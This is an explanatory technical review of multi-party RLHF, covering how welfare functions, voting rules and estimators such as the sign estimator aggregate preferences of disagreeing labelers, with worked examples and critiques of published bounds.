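# Multi-party RLHF with social welfare functions: aggregating the preferences of labelers who disagree

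## Before 2024: one reward model for people who disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a language model to respond as people want. People called labelers compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and further training pushes the language model toward responses that score well. Labelers often disagree, but the standard procedure fits one reward model to all their judgments. The language model is therefore trained toward a compromise that nobody chose.

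Multi-party RLHF is an attempt to make that choice openly. It learns a separate reward for each party. A party is a person or group whose preferences persist across prompts and whose comparisons are labeled as theirs. It then combines the rewards with a social welfare function, a formula from welfare economics that turns the parties' values into one score. Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024) set out to develop a theory of this approach in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*. They later rewrote the paper as *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, which was circulating by September 2026. The two versions have different objectives, bounds and examples, so it matters which one a claim comes from.

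"Pluralistic alignment" has several meanings. Zhong and colleagues use it in a collective sense, where one model serves everybody and its developer must decide how to weigh people against each other. Other researchers use it for a model that presents several reasonable views in one answer (Overton pluralism), one that users can steer toward a chosen viewpoint, or one whose answers match the distribution of views in the population. Personalization gives each user a separate reward or model, but a developer who ships one default behavior to all users still faces the collective problem.

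### From comparisons to a policy

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on a small set of good demonstrations. They sample pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask labelers which is better, and fit a reward model R to the answers. Then they train the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, because the reward model is unreliable far from it and training would exploit the errors. The result is a policy, the rule the model uses to choose a response to a prompt.

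Fitting R requires an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(a) − R(b))))

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely.

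The formula depends only on the difference between rewards. Adding 100 to all of a party's rewards doesn't change its choices, so no amount of data can determine the constant. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, since labelers only compare responses to the same prompt. A party that loves its favorite response can therefore produce the same data as one that finds it merely the least bad.

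Comparisons determine the scale of a party's rewards only because the BTL model fixes the amount of noise in advance. A party that picks a over b 73% of the time gets a reward gap of 1, and a party that does so 88% of the time gets a gap of 2. The data would look the same whether the more consistent party cares twice as much or just reads more carefully.

This is mostly harmless with a single party, since the response with the highest R also has the highest 10R + 100. But any rule that adds several parties' rewards, multiplies them or takes the lowest must first make them comparable.

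### Three rules and what each one needs

To decide which rules are reasonable, Zhong and colleagues take six axioms from the economist Hervé Moulin. Welfare must rise when one party gains and nobody loses (monotonicity). It must not depend on which party has which value (symmetry) or jump when values change slightly (continuity). A party that is indifferent between two policies must not affect which ranks higher (independence of unconcerned agents), and multiplying everyone's values by the same factor must not change the ranking (independence of common scale). Finally, a transfer from a better-off party to a worse-off one must not lower welfare if it leaves the total unchanged and does not reverse their positions (the Pigou-Dalton principle).

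The rules that satisfy all six form a single family with one parameter, α. For M parties with positive values u₁, …, u_M:

- W = the sum of the u_m^α, for 0 < α ≤ 1
- W = the product of the u_m, for α = 0
- W = minus the sum of the u_m^α, for α < 0

Lower values of α favor the worse-off more. At α = 1 the family gives the utilitarian rule, which maximizes the sum. At α = 0 it gives the Nash rule, which maximizes the product. As α falls toward minus infinity only the lowest value counts, which is the egalitarian rule. (The 2024 version calls this "leximin", though strict leximin would also break ties by the second-lowest value, then the third.)

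The three rules can produce different winners even in a tiny example. Suppose two parties value policy X at (9, 1), policy Y at (6, 3) and policy Z at (4, 4). The table lists each rule's scores for X, Y and Z, in that order, and then the winner. It also shows the results after multiplying party 2's values by 10, and after adding 10 to them instead.

| Rule | Original values | Party 2 times 10 | Party 2 plus 10 |
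|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (sum) | 10, 9, 8: X | 19, 36, 44: Z | 20, 19, 18: X |
| Nash (product) | 9, 18, 16: Y | 90, 180, 160: Y | 99, 78, 56: X |
| Egalitarian (lowest) | 1, 3, 4: Z | 9, 6, 4: X | 9, 6, 4: X |

Party 2 ranks the policies the same way in every case. Multiplying its values by 10 still changes the utilitarian choice from X to Z and the egalitarian choice from Z to X. The Nash choice stays the same because every product grows by the same factor. Adding 10 to Party 2's values changes the Nash and egalitarian choices, but the utilitarian choice stays the same because every sum grows by the same amount.

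Within this family, only the Nash rule is independent of individual scales, and only the utilitarian rule is independent of individual zeros. The utilitarian rule therefore requires the parties' rewards to be on a comparable scale, the Nash rule requires a meaningful zero for each party, and the egalitarian rule requires both. BTL data supply the scale by assumption but do not supply the zero, so the designer has to choose one for each party, the reward level from which its gains count. Nash's bargaining solution subtracts that level from each party's value before multiplying, so a constant added to both the value and the level cancels.

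### Two parties in one pool

Pooling means discarding the party labels and fitting one reward model to all the comparisons. Rawat points out that the fitted score depends on how developers sampled the pairs, what they assumed about the labels and which loss they minimized, so pooling does not recover a neutral human preference. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

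The revised version of Zhong and colleagues' paper gives an example in which party 1's rewards for three responses are 1, 1/2 and 0, and party 2's are 0, 1/2 and 1. The middle response is an obvious compromise. Party 1 prefers the first response to the middle one 62% of the time, and party 2 prefers the middle one to the first 62% of the time. With equally many comparisons from each party, every pooled comparison is 50-50, so the data give no basis for scoring any response above another.

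If the labels are not pooled, the compromise scores 1/4 under the Nash rule and 1/2 under the egalitarian rule, while either extreme scores 0 under both, so both rules select the compromise. All three responses total 1 under the utilitarian rule, so a utilitarian loses nothing by pooling here. But a policy that picks among the three at random gives each party 1/2 on average, as the compromise does. The compromise therefore scores higher under the Nash and egalitarian rules only if welfare is computed for each response separately, or if the policy has to settle on one response.

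The 2024 version has a similar example that works less well. Half the population gives response A a reward of 1, C a reward of 1 − ε and B a reward of 0, for some ε between 0 and 1. The other half swaps the rewards for A and B. According to the 2024 version, pooled comparisons cannot separate the three responses, so the trained policy picks uniformly at random and earns an average reward below 2/3, while a policy built on separate rewards could recommend only B and earn 1 − ε. The 2024 version names the wrong response here, since C earns 1 − ε and B earns 1/2 on average.

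The larger claim also fails under the paper's own BTL model when ε is below 1/2. With ε = 0.1, the first half of the population is nearly indifferent between A and C and picks C about 48% of the time. The second half strongly prefers C to A and picks it about 71% of the time. Pooled, C beats A in about 59% of comparisons, and by symmetry it beats B equally often. The pooled reward model therefore ranks C, the compromise, highest, because under BTL noise the choice frequencies reflect how strong preferences are. The paper's claim describes labelers who never err. They always choose the response with the higher reward, so each pair splits evenly and the data don't show how strong anyone's preference is.

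At ε = 1/2, the 2024 example becomes the revised one, and every comparison is evenly split. Above 1/2, the compromise loses to both extremes and has a lower total reward than either. An appendix to the 2024 version shows that, for two equally large parties, the pooled majority between any two responses always favors the one with the larger summed reward, because the average of two logistic probabilities exceeds one half exactly when the two reward gaps sum to more than zero. Pooled majorities are therefore utilitarian here, and pooling leaves no way to choose a different welfare function. This result is not guaranteed to hold with a third party.

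### A Borda count nobody asked for

Even with two parties, the pooled reward model does not always follow the pooled majorities. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats a labeler's identity as "hidden context", which affects the answers but is not given to the reward model. The paper proves that the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count if data is unlimited, pairs are drawn uniformly at random, and the reward model is flexible enough to give each response any score. A response's Borda count here is its average chance of winning across all the alternatives. In the voting rule of that name, a candidate earns a point for each rival that a voter ranks lower.

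At the best fit, the number of wins the reward model predicts for each response matches the number in the data, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores rank responses in the same order as their win rates.

How a Borda count ranks two responses can depend on which other responses are in the pool. Suppose two equally large parties value response D at (8, 0), E at (3, 4) and F at (0, 1). D has the largest sum and narrowly beats E in the pooled comparisons, by 50.6% to 49.4%. But E beats F 95% of the time and D beats F only 63% of the time, so the pooled reward model ranks E first. If F is removed, D ranks first, even though neither party has changed its opinion of D or E.

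In a more practical example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps most users a little but hurts low-income students a lot. To use invented numbers, if the information is worth 10 to a fifth of users and −1 to the rest, its average value is 1.2, yet under BTL noise it wins only about 42% of comparisons. A labeler can't choose the same option more than 100% of the time, so past a certain point a stronger preference barely changes the results.

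That is not always a defect, since a model that caters to whoever feels most strongly has its own dangers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking agrees with the ranking by average utility if hidden context acts like independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every response. They also prove that when labelers reveal only which response they prefer, no deterministic method using only unlabeled comparisons can guarantee that agreement in general. They note that a Borda count gives labelers a reason to misreport, a problem that later work on strategic labelers examined.

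Their experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which half the comparisons were labeled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The halves differ by labeling instruction, not by party, but a reward model trained on the mixture has the same difficulty. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into harmful answers, and paired each prompt with one safe and one harmful response. A reward model trained on the harmlessness half preferred the harmful response for 3.7% of the prompts, one trained on the helpfulness half for 52.4%, and one trained on everything for 25.1%. To reduce this rate, they predicted a distribution of scores for each response and ranked responses by its low end. The better variant brought the rate down to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This method helps when nobody recorded which half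 each comparison came from, but it does not let anyone choose among welfare rules.

### Consensus statements at DeepMind

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) tried to build a model that would write statements a divided group could endorse. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, in 746 groups, and asked them political questions, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. Each participant wrote a short opinion. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind language model fine-tuned on earlier drafts that participants had rated as well written, generated 16 candidate statements from these opinions. A reward model then used each person's written opinion to predict how much they would agree with each candidate. A welfare function combined the predictions to select a statement, which the group rated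 on a seven-point scale.

The welfare function chose among finished drafts and did not serve as a training objective, so this is not RLHF in the usual sense. The participants were also not parties in the sense used here, because the reward model's only information about each person was an opinion on one question. But the predictions stayed separate until an explicit rule combined them. The rules came from the family described above, with the parameter running in the opposite direction: 0 for utilitarian, 1 for Nash, and infinity for egalitarian.

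Under the utilitarian rule, participants preferred the statements to those from merely prompted versions of Chinchilla more than 70% of the time, and preferred their favorite statement to their favorite opinion from another member 65% of the time. In 40.8% of the rounds where the group started out divided, at least one statement won everyone's agreement. The statements also depended on whose opinions were included. When the researchers left out some participants' opinions without telling them, those participants rated their agreement with the result about half a point lower on the scale.

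In a separate evaluation, however, Bakker and colleagues found that switching from the utilitarian rule to the Nash or egalitarian rule did not meaningfully change the average rating or the rating from the most dissenting member. They attributed this to the utilitarian rule already raising the lowest rating, which left little room for the other rules to improve it. They declined to conclude that the choice of rule affects behavior.

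Zhong and colleagues responded in the 2024 version that the null result was a special case produced by one particular data distribution, and that the experiment had ignored zero rewards, which shape what each person counts as an acceptable agreement. The objection has some merit. Bakker and colleagues turned the ratings into pairwise comparisons and trained the reward model on those, so the data did not fix the zero point of anyone's score, and both the Nash and the egalitarian choice can depend on it. Another possible explanation is that sixteen drafts by one model, for four or five people, may rarely include options as far apart as X, Y and Z. Zhong and colleagues did not reanalyze the ratings to find out which explanation was right.

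## March 2024: separate rewards, three welfare rules and what each costs in data

Bakker and colleagues used a welfare function to pick among sixteen finished drafts. Zhong and colleagues wanted to bound how far a trained policy's welfare can fall short of the best achievable, given a fixed set of comparisons from each party. They called this shortfall the suboptimality. Their analysis extends earlier work on a single party.

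### The single-party baseline

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that d numbers, called features, describe each response to a prompt. In a language model, these are usually the internal representation just before the last layer. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, so learning it means estimating d weights. They show that after n comparisons, the standard maximum-likelihood fit predicts the reward gaps between the compared responses with a root-mean-square error of order √(d/n).

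A policy can perform badly even when the average error in the estimated rewards is small. It picks the response with the highest estimated reward, and that estimate is often too high by chance, especially if the response rarely appeared in the data. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which a policy that maximizes the fitted rewards loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons are used to fit them.

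The paper's remedy is pessimism, which means scoring each policy by the worst rewards still consistent with the data. With linear rewards, this score equals the policy's estimated value minus a penalty, which is larger when the data cover the policy's responses poorly. If the true reward is among those consistent with the data, no policy's score exceeds its true value. Because the chosen policy has the highest score, its true value falls short of the best policy's by at most the gap between the best policy's true value and its score. The data therefore need to cover only the best policy well.

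The resulting bound is of order C* × √(d/n), where the coverage coefficient C* is large when the dataset contains little information about the best policy's responses. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. But this factor grows exponentially with the largest possible reward, and is about 150 if rewards range from −5 to 5.

### Four steps from labeled comparisons to one policy

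With M parties and n comparisons from each, the obvious extension is to estimate d weights for each party separately. Zhong and colleagues instead assume that all the parties' rewards depend on the same r combinations of features, with r much smaller than d. They took this idea from research on learning several related tasks at once, in particular from Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, who studied regression problems that share a low-dimensional representation. The algorithm has four steps:

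1. Fit all the parties' rewards together. Party m's weights are θ_m = Uα_m, where U is a d × r matrix common to everyone and α_m is a list of r numbers specific to that party. The fit chooses U and every α_m to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.
2. Build a confidence set around each party's estimated weights. It contains all the weights whose predicted reward gaps, on that party's own comparisons, stay within a proven error bound of the estimate.
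3. Score each policy by the lowest welfare it gets under any combination of rewards from these sets.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The welfare rule enters only at step 3, so a developer can switch from Nash to utilitarian without fitting the rewards again.

The guarantees assume that each party answers according to the BTL model with a linear reward, and that the dataset records which party made each comparison. The parties' rewards must together use all r shared directions, with none much weaker than the others. The compared responses must also differ in all d feature directions, or some weights would never affect a choice.

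The assumption about shared directions excludes a case that matters for pluralism. Suppose all parties but one have the same reward, and the dissenter's reward lies along a direction nobody else uses. The dissenter's direction is then M − 1 times weaker than the majority's, so the theorem does not apply when M is large. In *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026) show that for linear regression in this situation, the best achievable error in finding the shared directions is of order √(d/n), unless there are many more tasks than observations per task. The dissenter could do about as well with its own data alone, so a party with unusual preferences gets little help from everyone else's comparisons.

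### How much sharing helps

Theorem 1 of the 2024 version bounds the error in each party's estimated reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, and ignoring constants, it is at most

√[ (r² + d·r²·log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n ]

for every party at once. The r² term covers the party's own coefficients. The term with d in it is the cost of finding the shared directions, which the parties split among them. The last term is the price of being right about all M parties simultaneously, and it is small.

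With d = 4096, r = 10 and M = 10,000 parties, the first two terms come to 100 + 341 = 441, compared with 4096 for a party learning alone. The error depends on the square root of these figures, so sharing cuts it to about a third. With 500 parties the same terms come to about 6,900, which is worse than learning alone. In this bound, sharing starts to help at around 850 parties. It never helps if r is 64 or more, because r² alone is then at least 4096.

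These thresholds reflect the proof more than the problem. With r = 10 and M = 500, the shared matrix has 40,960 entries and the parties have 5,000 coefficients, or about 92 unknowns per party. A bound that scaled with the number of unknowns would show a large benefit from sharing. Researchers have proved such bounds for linear regression, where each observation is a number rather than a choice. Ding, Du and Fang (2026), in *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning …*, list two earlier methods whose average squared error is of order dr/(Mn), up to logarithmic factors, when there are fewer tasks than features. Ding, Du and Fang achieve the same rate by gradient descent on a likelihood, improving on the dr²/(Mn) in earlier guarantees for likelihood methods. No method can beat dr/(Mn) by more than logarithmic factors.

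A more serious restriction is that Theorem 1 requires n to be much larger than d + log(M/δ), so each party has to supply many more than 4096 comparisons before the bound applies. Zhong and colleagues remark that about r² samples per party suffice when there are many parties, which would be 100 in this example, but their theorem doesn't cover parties that supply so few. If each party supplied ten times d, or about 41,000 comparisons, 10,000 parties would have to make about 410 million. No individual labeler makes 41,000 comparisons, so in practice a party would have to be a large group, and a developer would need hundreds of such groups before the bound showed any benefit from sharing.

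Once n is large enough, the theorem does offer higher accuracy from the same data. With 44,100 comparisons per party, the bound for the example with 10,000 parties is 0.1 with sharing and about 0.3 without it, again ignoring constants.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reached much the same result at about the same time. Its method also learns a reward for each person through a shared representation. For linear representations, its bound has the same r² and dr²/M terms, up to logarithms, and its proof also needs on the order of d comparisons from each person.

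It is not clear that this many comparisons are needed. A BTL comparison is a yes-or-no answer whose probability depends on a weighted sum of feature differences, so learning from comparisons is a form of binary classification. Cai and colleagues study binary classification with a shared subspace and prove matching upper and lower bounds when each task has at least about r observations. Their method averages each task's feature vectors, weighted by the answers, and then finds the r directions that best fit these averages. Each average is very noisy, but the noise points in no particular direction, so the shared directions stand out once there are enough tasks. The proof assumes Gaussian features. Differences between a language model's representations of two responses may not be Gaussian, so the result doesn't repair Theorem 1, but it does show that learning from binary answers doesn't always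 require many more than d observations per task.

### Measuring gains from the worst response

Theorems 2, 5 and 6 bound the suboptimality under the Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian rules. All three bounds have the same form:

suboptimality ≲ M × (the error bound of Theorem 1) × C*

The rules differ in C*. The utilitarian rule only requires the data to cover the best policy, as in the single-party case, while the other two also require the data to cover each party's worst response to each prompt.

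The worst responses matter because the Nash and egalitarian rules need a zero reward, which comparisons cannot supply. Zhong and colleagues set each party's zero at the reward of its worst available response. A party's gain is then the difference between two of its own rewards, so the unknown constant cancels. But the algorithm has to estimate the reward of the worst response as well as the reward of the response it is considering. If it rates a party's worst response too low, that party looks better off than it is under every policy, and a Nash or egalitarian rule will give that party too little weight. This mistake does not affect the utilitarian choice.

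This condition is hard to meet for a language model. The possible responses include every string the model could produce, and a party's least favorite is likely to be abusive or dangerous, while preference datasets mostly compare plausible answers. The assumption that feature differences vary in all d directions keeps C* finite, but not necessarily small. If no feature vector is longer than L, the differences between them have an average variance of at most 4L²/d per direction. With d = 4096, a response of length L pointing in the direction where the differences vary least has a coefficient of at least 32.

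The choice of zero also has a normative drawback. Suppose the policies X, Y and Z from the earlier table are three responses to one prompt, with values (9, 1), (6, 3) and (4, 4). Measured from each party's worst response, which is Z for party 1 and X for party 2, the gains are (5, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3), so both the Nash and egalitarian rules choose Y. Now suppose there is a fourth response worth 4 to party 1 and −9 to party 2. Nobody would choose it, but it lowers party 2's zero by 10. The gains for X, Y and Z become (5, 10), (2, 12) and (0, 13), and both rules switch to X, party 2's least preferred of the original three, only because a response it likes even less was added.

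A developer could avoid this by choosing a different reference point, such as a refusal or the pre-RLHF model's response. The constant would still cancel, and the data would have to cover the reference response, which is much easier than covering every party's worst case.

### Is there a separation from single-party RLHF?

In the abstract of the 2024 version, Zhong and colleagues say that their results show a separation between the sample complexities of multi-party and single-party RLHF, and conclude that the multi-party problem is statistically more demanding. Apart from the shared representation, their bounds differ from the single-party one mainly in the factor M. This factor has a different origin under each rule, and it doesn't show under any of them that disagreement itself makes learning harder.

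A factor of M, the number of parties, appears for the utilitarian rule because the 2024 version defines welfare as the sum of the parties' values. If each value may be off by 0.1, the sum over 10,000 parties may be off by 1,000, but the sum is also 10,000 times larger than a typical party's value. Dividing by M removes the factor and gives the average, which ranks the policies identically.

For the egalitarian rule, the factor M comes from a loose step in the proof. The error in the minimum is at most the largest error in any party's value, however many parties there are. The proof instead bounds it by the sum of all the errors, which is valid but looser than necessary. In the example with 10,000 parties, with C* set to 1 and constants ignored, getting the bound down to 0.1 takes 44,100 comparisons per party without the factor M and about 4.4 trillion with it.

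For the Nash rule, the proof compares two products of M gains by changing one party's gain at a time. Each change alters the product by that party's error times all the other gains. If the weight vectors have length at most B and the feature vectors at most L, rewards lie between −BL and BL, so no gain exceeds 2BL. The total difference is therefore at most M × (error) × (2BL)^(M−1). Theorem 2 treats the last factor as a constant and omits it, but it is constant only if M is fixed. With 2BL = 2 and 24 parties, it is 2²³, or more than 8 million.

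The Nash welfare is on the same inflated scale, since a product of 24 gains of 2 each is nearly 17 million, so a large absolute error in it may mean very little. If each of 24 gains is overestimated by 1%, the product is about 27% too high but the geometric mean is only 1% too high. The omitted factor still matters to anyone using the theorem to judge how the data requirement grows with the number of parties, because the bound looks linear but actually grows exponentially.

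The claimed separation also relies on Theorem 3, a lower bound showing that no algorithm can do much better. Its proof uses M copies of the same party, so the Nash welfare is one party's gain raised to the power M. A small loss in that gain lowers the welfare by the loss times M times the gain to the power M − 1. The proof again treats the gain to the power M − 1 as a constant and keeps the factor M. Since identical parties agree about everything, this factor measures how a product magnifies errors and would appear even without disagreement. Identical parties also have rewards along a single direction, so for r above 1 they violate the assumption about shared directions that the upper bounds depend on.

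Even with M in both bounds, a gap of √r remains when there are many parties. Park and colleagues report the same gap in their results for linear representations and leave it as an open problem.

Each party needs its own n comparisons, so the total data required grows with the number of parties, M. The coefficient C* is the largest over all the parties, so one party with poor data weakens the guarantee for everyone. This is hard to avoid under the egalitarian rule, because the party with poor data may be the worst-off one.

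### Approximate Pareto efficiency

The 2024 version also includes a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the parties are weighted. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy makes somebody better off without making anyone worse off. Zhong and colleagues use a slightly weaker condition, calling a policy τ-approximately Pareto efficient if no other policy raises some party's value by a fraction τ or more without making anyone worse off. The learned Nash policy satisfies this condition with τ of order M × (the error bound) × C* (Theorem 4).

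If values are measured from the zero reward, an alternative that raised one party's gain by a fraction τ and lowered nobody's would raise the Nash welfare, which is the product of the gains, by at least the same fraction. The learned policy would therefore fall short of the best Nash welfare by at least τ times its own welfare. Theorem 2 limits that shortfall, so τ is at most the shortfall divided by the learned policy's welfare. If some party's gain is close to zero, the welfare is too, and the limit on τ becomes very weak.

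The factor M arises here because small errors for each party compound in the product. Suppose there are 24 parties, and an alternative policy would help one of them a lot and leave the other 23 exactly as they are. If the algorithm slightly underrates the alternative for each of those 23, the combined error can outweigh the large benefit to the one party. With an error bound of 0.1 and C* = 1, τ is about 2.4 before constants, which would allow an alternative that more than triples one party's value without lowering anyone else's.

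Exact Pareto efficiency is also a weak standard. Policies X, Y and Z all meet it, including the one that gives party 1 a value of 9 and party 2 a value of 1. The egalitarian rule in the 2024 version can fail even this standard, because it is indifferent between (3, 3) and (3, 8).

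## 2024 to 2025: voting rules, the worst-off group and strategic labelers

The utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules assume that each party has a score for every response. But a person may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and no set of scores can represent those preferences. In the second half of the 2024 version, Zhong and colleagues drop rewards and treat the parties as voters.

### A lottery instead of a score

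For each prompt, they describe a party by a preference matrix, with one entry for every pair of responses:

N(a, b) = 2 × P(the party prefers a to b) − 1

An entry of 1 means the party always prefers a, −1 that it always prefers b, and 0 that it is evenly split. The algorithm estimates each party's matrix from that party's comparisons and averages the matrices, so a party that supplies twice as many comparisons gets no extra influence.

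The averaged matrix may not single out a best response. Suppose three parties rank the responses a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two parties to one. Zhong and colleagues therefore look for the von Neumann winner, a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats in average pairwise preference. In this example it gives each response a probability of 1/3. Such a lottery always exists, because the matrix describes a game in which two players pick responses a and b, and the first wins N(a, b) from the second. The game is the same for both players, so each has a strategy that does not lose on average. If one response beats every other, the lottery always picks it.

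Pessimism enters as a penalty on each entry of the averaged matrix. The penalty is larger when some party has rarely compared that pair. The algorithm then chooses the lottery with the best worst-case result in the penalized game. Theorem 8 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no other lottery beats the learned one by more than

ε = 8A × log(4MSA²/δ) × √(C*/n)

on average, where A is the number of responses and S the number of prompts. The number of parties M appears only inside the logarithm, since an average of M entries is never further off than the worst of them. The bound is still loose in this respect, because independent errors partly cancel in an average.

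The factor A is a bigger obstacle because a language model can produce more responses than any dataset could list. C* is also finite only if the data include comparisons of every response in the winning lottery with every alternative. The method is therefore better suited to choosing from a short, fixed list than to training a chatbot.

### Options that everyone ranks lower

Theorem 9 limits how often the learned lottery picks a response b if every party likes another response a at least as much and at least one party prefers a. The proof moves all of b's probability to a. The new lottery beats the learned one by at least p(b)² × N(a, b), where p(b) is b's probability in the learned lottery and N is the averaged matrix. No lottery can beat the learned one by more than ε, so p(b) is at most √(ε / N(a, b)). With ε = 0.01, this limit is 10% if everyone always prefers a, but 50% if the average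 preference for a is 0.04.

The proof requires each party's preferences to be transitive. If a party prefers a to b, then a must do at least as well as b in that party's comparisons with any third response. Zhong and colleagues show why with an example in which every party always prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. The von Neumann winner then gives each response a probability of one third, including b, even though everyone prefers a to b. The theorem therefore does not cover the circular preferences that were the reason for dropping rewards, but it does cover transitive preferences that do not follow the BTL model.

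No lottery can protect every party either. An appendix to the 2024 version considers M parties that each have a different favorite response and always choose it over any other. At least one party's favorite must then have a probability of at most 1/M, so with ten parties, at least one party gets its favorite no more than 10% of the time.

### A simulation with two parties

The revised version tests the method on one prompt with three responses. Party 1 gives them rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0, and party 2 gives them 0.2, 1 and 0. With equal weights, the first response beats the second by 51% to 49%. But party 2 supplies twice as many comparisons, so pooling the raw comparisons makes the second response the winner. Zhong and colleagues ran 500 repetitions at each sample size, with between 400 and 4,000 comparisons from party 1. As the sample size grew, the loss of their method fell toward zero,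 while the loss from pooling stayed at about 0.02.

This tests equal weighting more than it tests lotteries, since one response beats both others and there is therefore no cycle. Pooling would also have found the right winner if it had given each of party 2's comparisons half weight. Once the matrices are averaged, the rule cannot distinguish two parties that disagree from two that are undecided. Party labels affect the weights and the penalties, but they don't let the developer choose a welfare function.

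The theory is also conservative in this simulation. With 4,000 comparisons from party 1, the penalty on each pair is about 0.10, five times the margin between the top two responses. Even if the estimated preferences were exact, the algorithm would split its choice between those two responses about 60-40. The 2024 bound gives ε of about 4.8 at this sample size (taking C* = 3, which counts only pairs of different responses), although the loss cannot exceed 1.

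### When the vote and the total disagree

Zhong and colleagues note that under the BTL model, the von Neumann winner is also the utilitarian choice when there are one or two parties. With three parties, the two can differ. For example, if the parties' reward gaps between a first and a second response are +5, −2 and −2, the total is +1, so the utilitarian rule picks the first response. But the parties prefer that response 99.3%, 11.9% and 11.9% of the time, an average of 41%, so the von Neumann winner is the second response.

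As in the Pell Grant example, a very strong preference barely changes the result. If the first party's gap were +50, the average would rise only to 41.3%.

### Recovering average utility from pooled choices

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, try to recover the utilitarian ranking without knowing who made which comparison. They first show that the standard fit gives people unequal influence. If rewards are linear and feature differences are normally distributed, the fitted weights are proportional to an average of people's own weights, in which each person counts in proportion to the average variance of their answers. Influence therefore falls from close to full for someone who is nearly undecided to hardly any for someone who almost always answers a given comparison the same way.

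The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, changes the loss function. The standard cross-entropy loss depends on how confident the reward model was in each prediction. The sign estimator instead fits the reward function to agree with as many recorded choices as possible. For any pair of responses, which one the majority preferred then matters more than the size of the majority.

The guarantee assumes that people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average, as they are when tastes are normally distributed, which economists often assume. The majority then always prefers the response with the higher average utility. Two equally weighted parties always satisfy this condition, because they lie at equal distances on either side of their average. That also explains why the von Neumann winner is utilitarian for two parties. With gaps of +5, −2 and −2, which are not symmetric, the sign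 estimator would pick the second response too.

The sign estimator would also fail on an example that Aouad and colleagues use against the standard fit. In that example, 70% of people prefer one option slightly, by 1, and the rest dislike it by a large amount M. The standard fit favors the option however large M is. The sign estimator does too, because the option wins at least 51% of the pooled comparisons.

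With linear rewards, the method recovers the direction of the average weights, which is enough to rank responses. The error in that direction shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a typical estimator. Earlier methods that allowed equally general differences between people converged more slowly as the number of features grew. The constant in the new bound can still grow exponentially with the number of features if feature differences extend well beyond the region that the data reliably cover. Finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable in general, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation that they make steeper during training.

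Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 synthetic personas, built from real Americans' answers to about 500 survey questions each. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer over another in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a linear utility to each persona, treated these utilities as the truth and sampled choices from them. With 200,000 comparisons, the standard fit was 63 degrees from the true average direction, and the sign estimator was 41 degrees from it. The standard fit disagreed with the true average ranking on about 12% of pairs, compared with 8% for the sign estimator. They did not impose symmetry, the method's main assumption, on the personas, so the method tolerates some violation of it. But a language model generated the preferences, and the "true" utilities were linear, as both estimators assumed.

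### Hidden groups, personal rewards and axioms

The sign estimator works only for the utilitarian rule, since an average doesn't show who is worst off. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the egalitarian rule. It assumes that labelers belong to a few groups but that nobody recorded who belongs to which. Its algorithm alternates between assigning each labeler to a group and fitting a reward model to each group's choices. It then trains one policy to raise the expected reward of the worst-off group. The paper also proves that a single reward model cannot align a policy with sufficiently diverse groups.

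Their experiments used GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, both small models for 2024. They reported that win rates rose by more than 16% on average compared with ordinary RLHF, and by more than 33% for minority groups, without a loss for the majority. The experiments tested an egalitarian rule as a training objective, whereas Bakker and colleagues' study worked with sixteen finished drafts.

In a comparison by Aouad and colleagues, the group-finding step recovered the average utility better than the standard fit did when it used two groups. It did worse with three or five groups, and the sign estimator beat all of these versions. These results are only weak evidence about how well MaxMin-RLHF achieves its actual goal of helping the worst-off group, but they show that the number of groups matters. For an egalitarian rule, that number is also a choice about fairness, because if the algorithm merges a small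 minority into a larger group, the minority's own reward no longer counts toward the minimum.

Park and colleagues' shared representation gave much the same error bound as Zhong and colleagues' method, but they offered developers more options. One is to learn a separate reward for each person or each cluster of similar people. Larger clusters supply more data per reward model but blur more differences between people. Another is to combine individual rewards by a utilitarian or leximin rule, for which they also proved sample bounds. A third is to aggregate opinions that people report as probabilities, without learning rewards. For this option, they designed a mechanism that makes honest reporting each person's best strategy.

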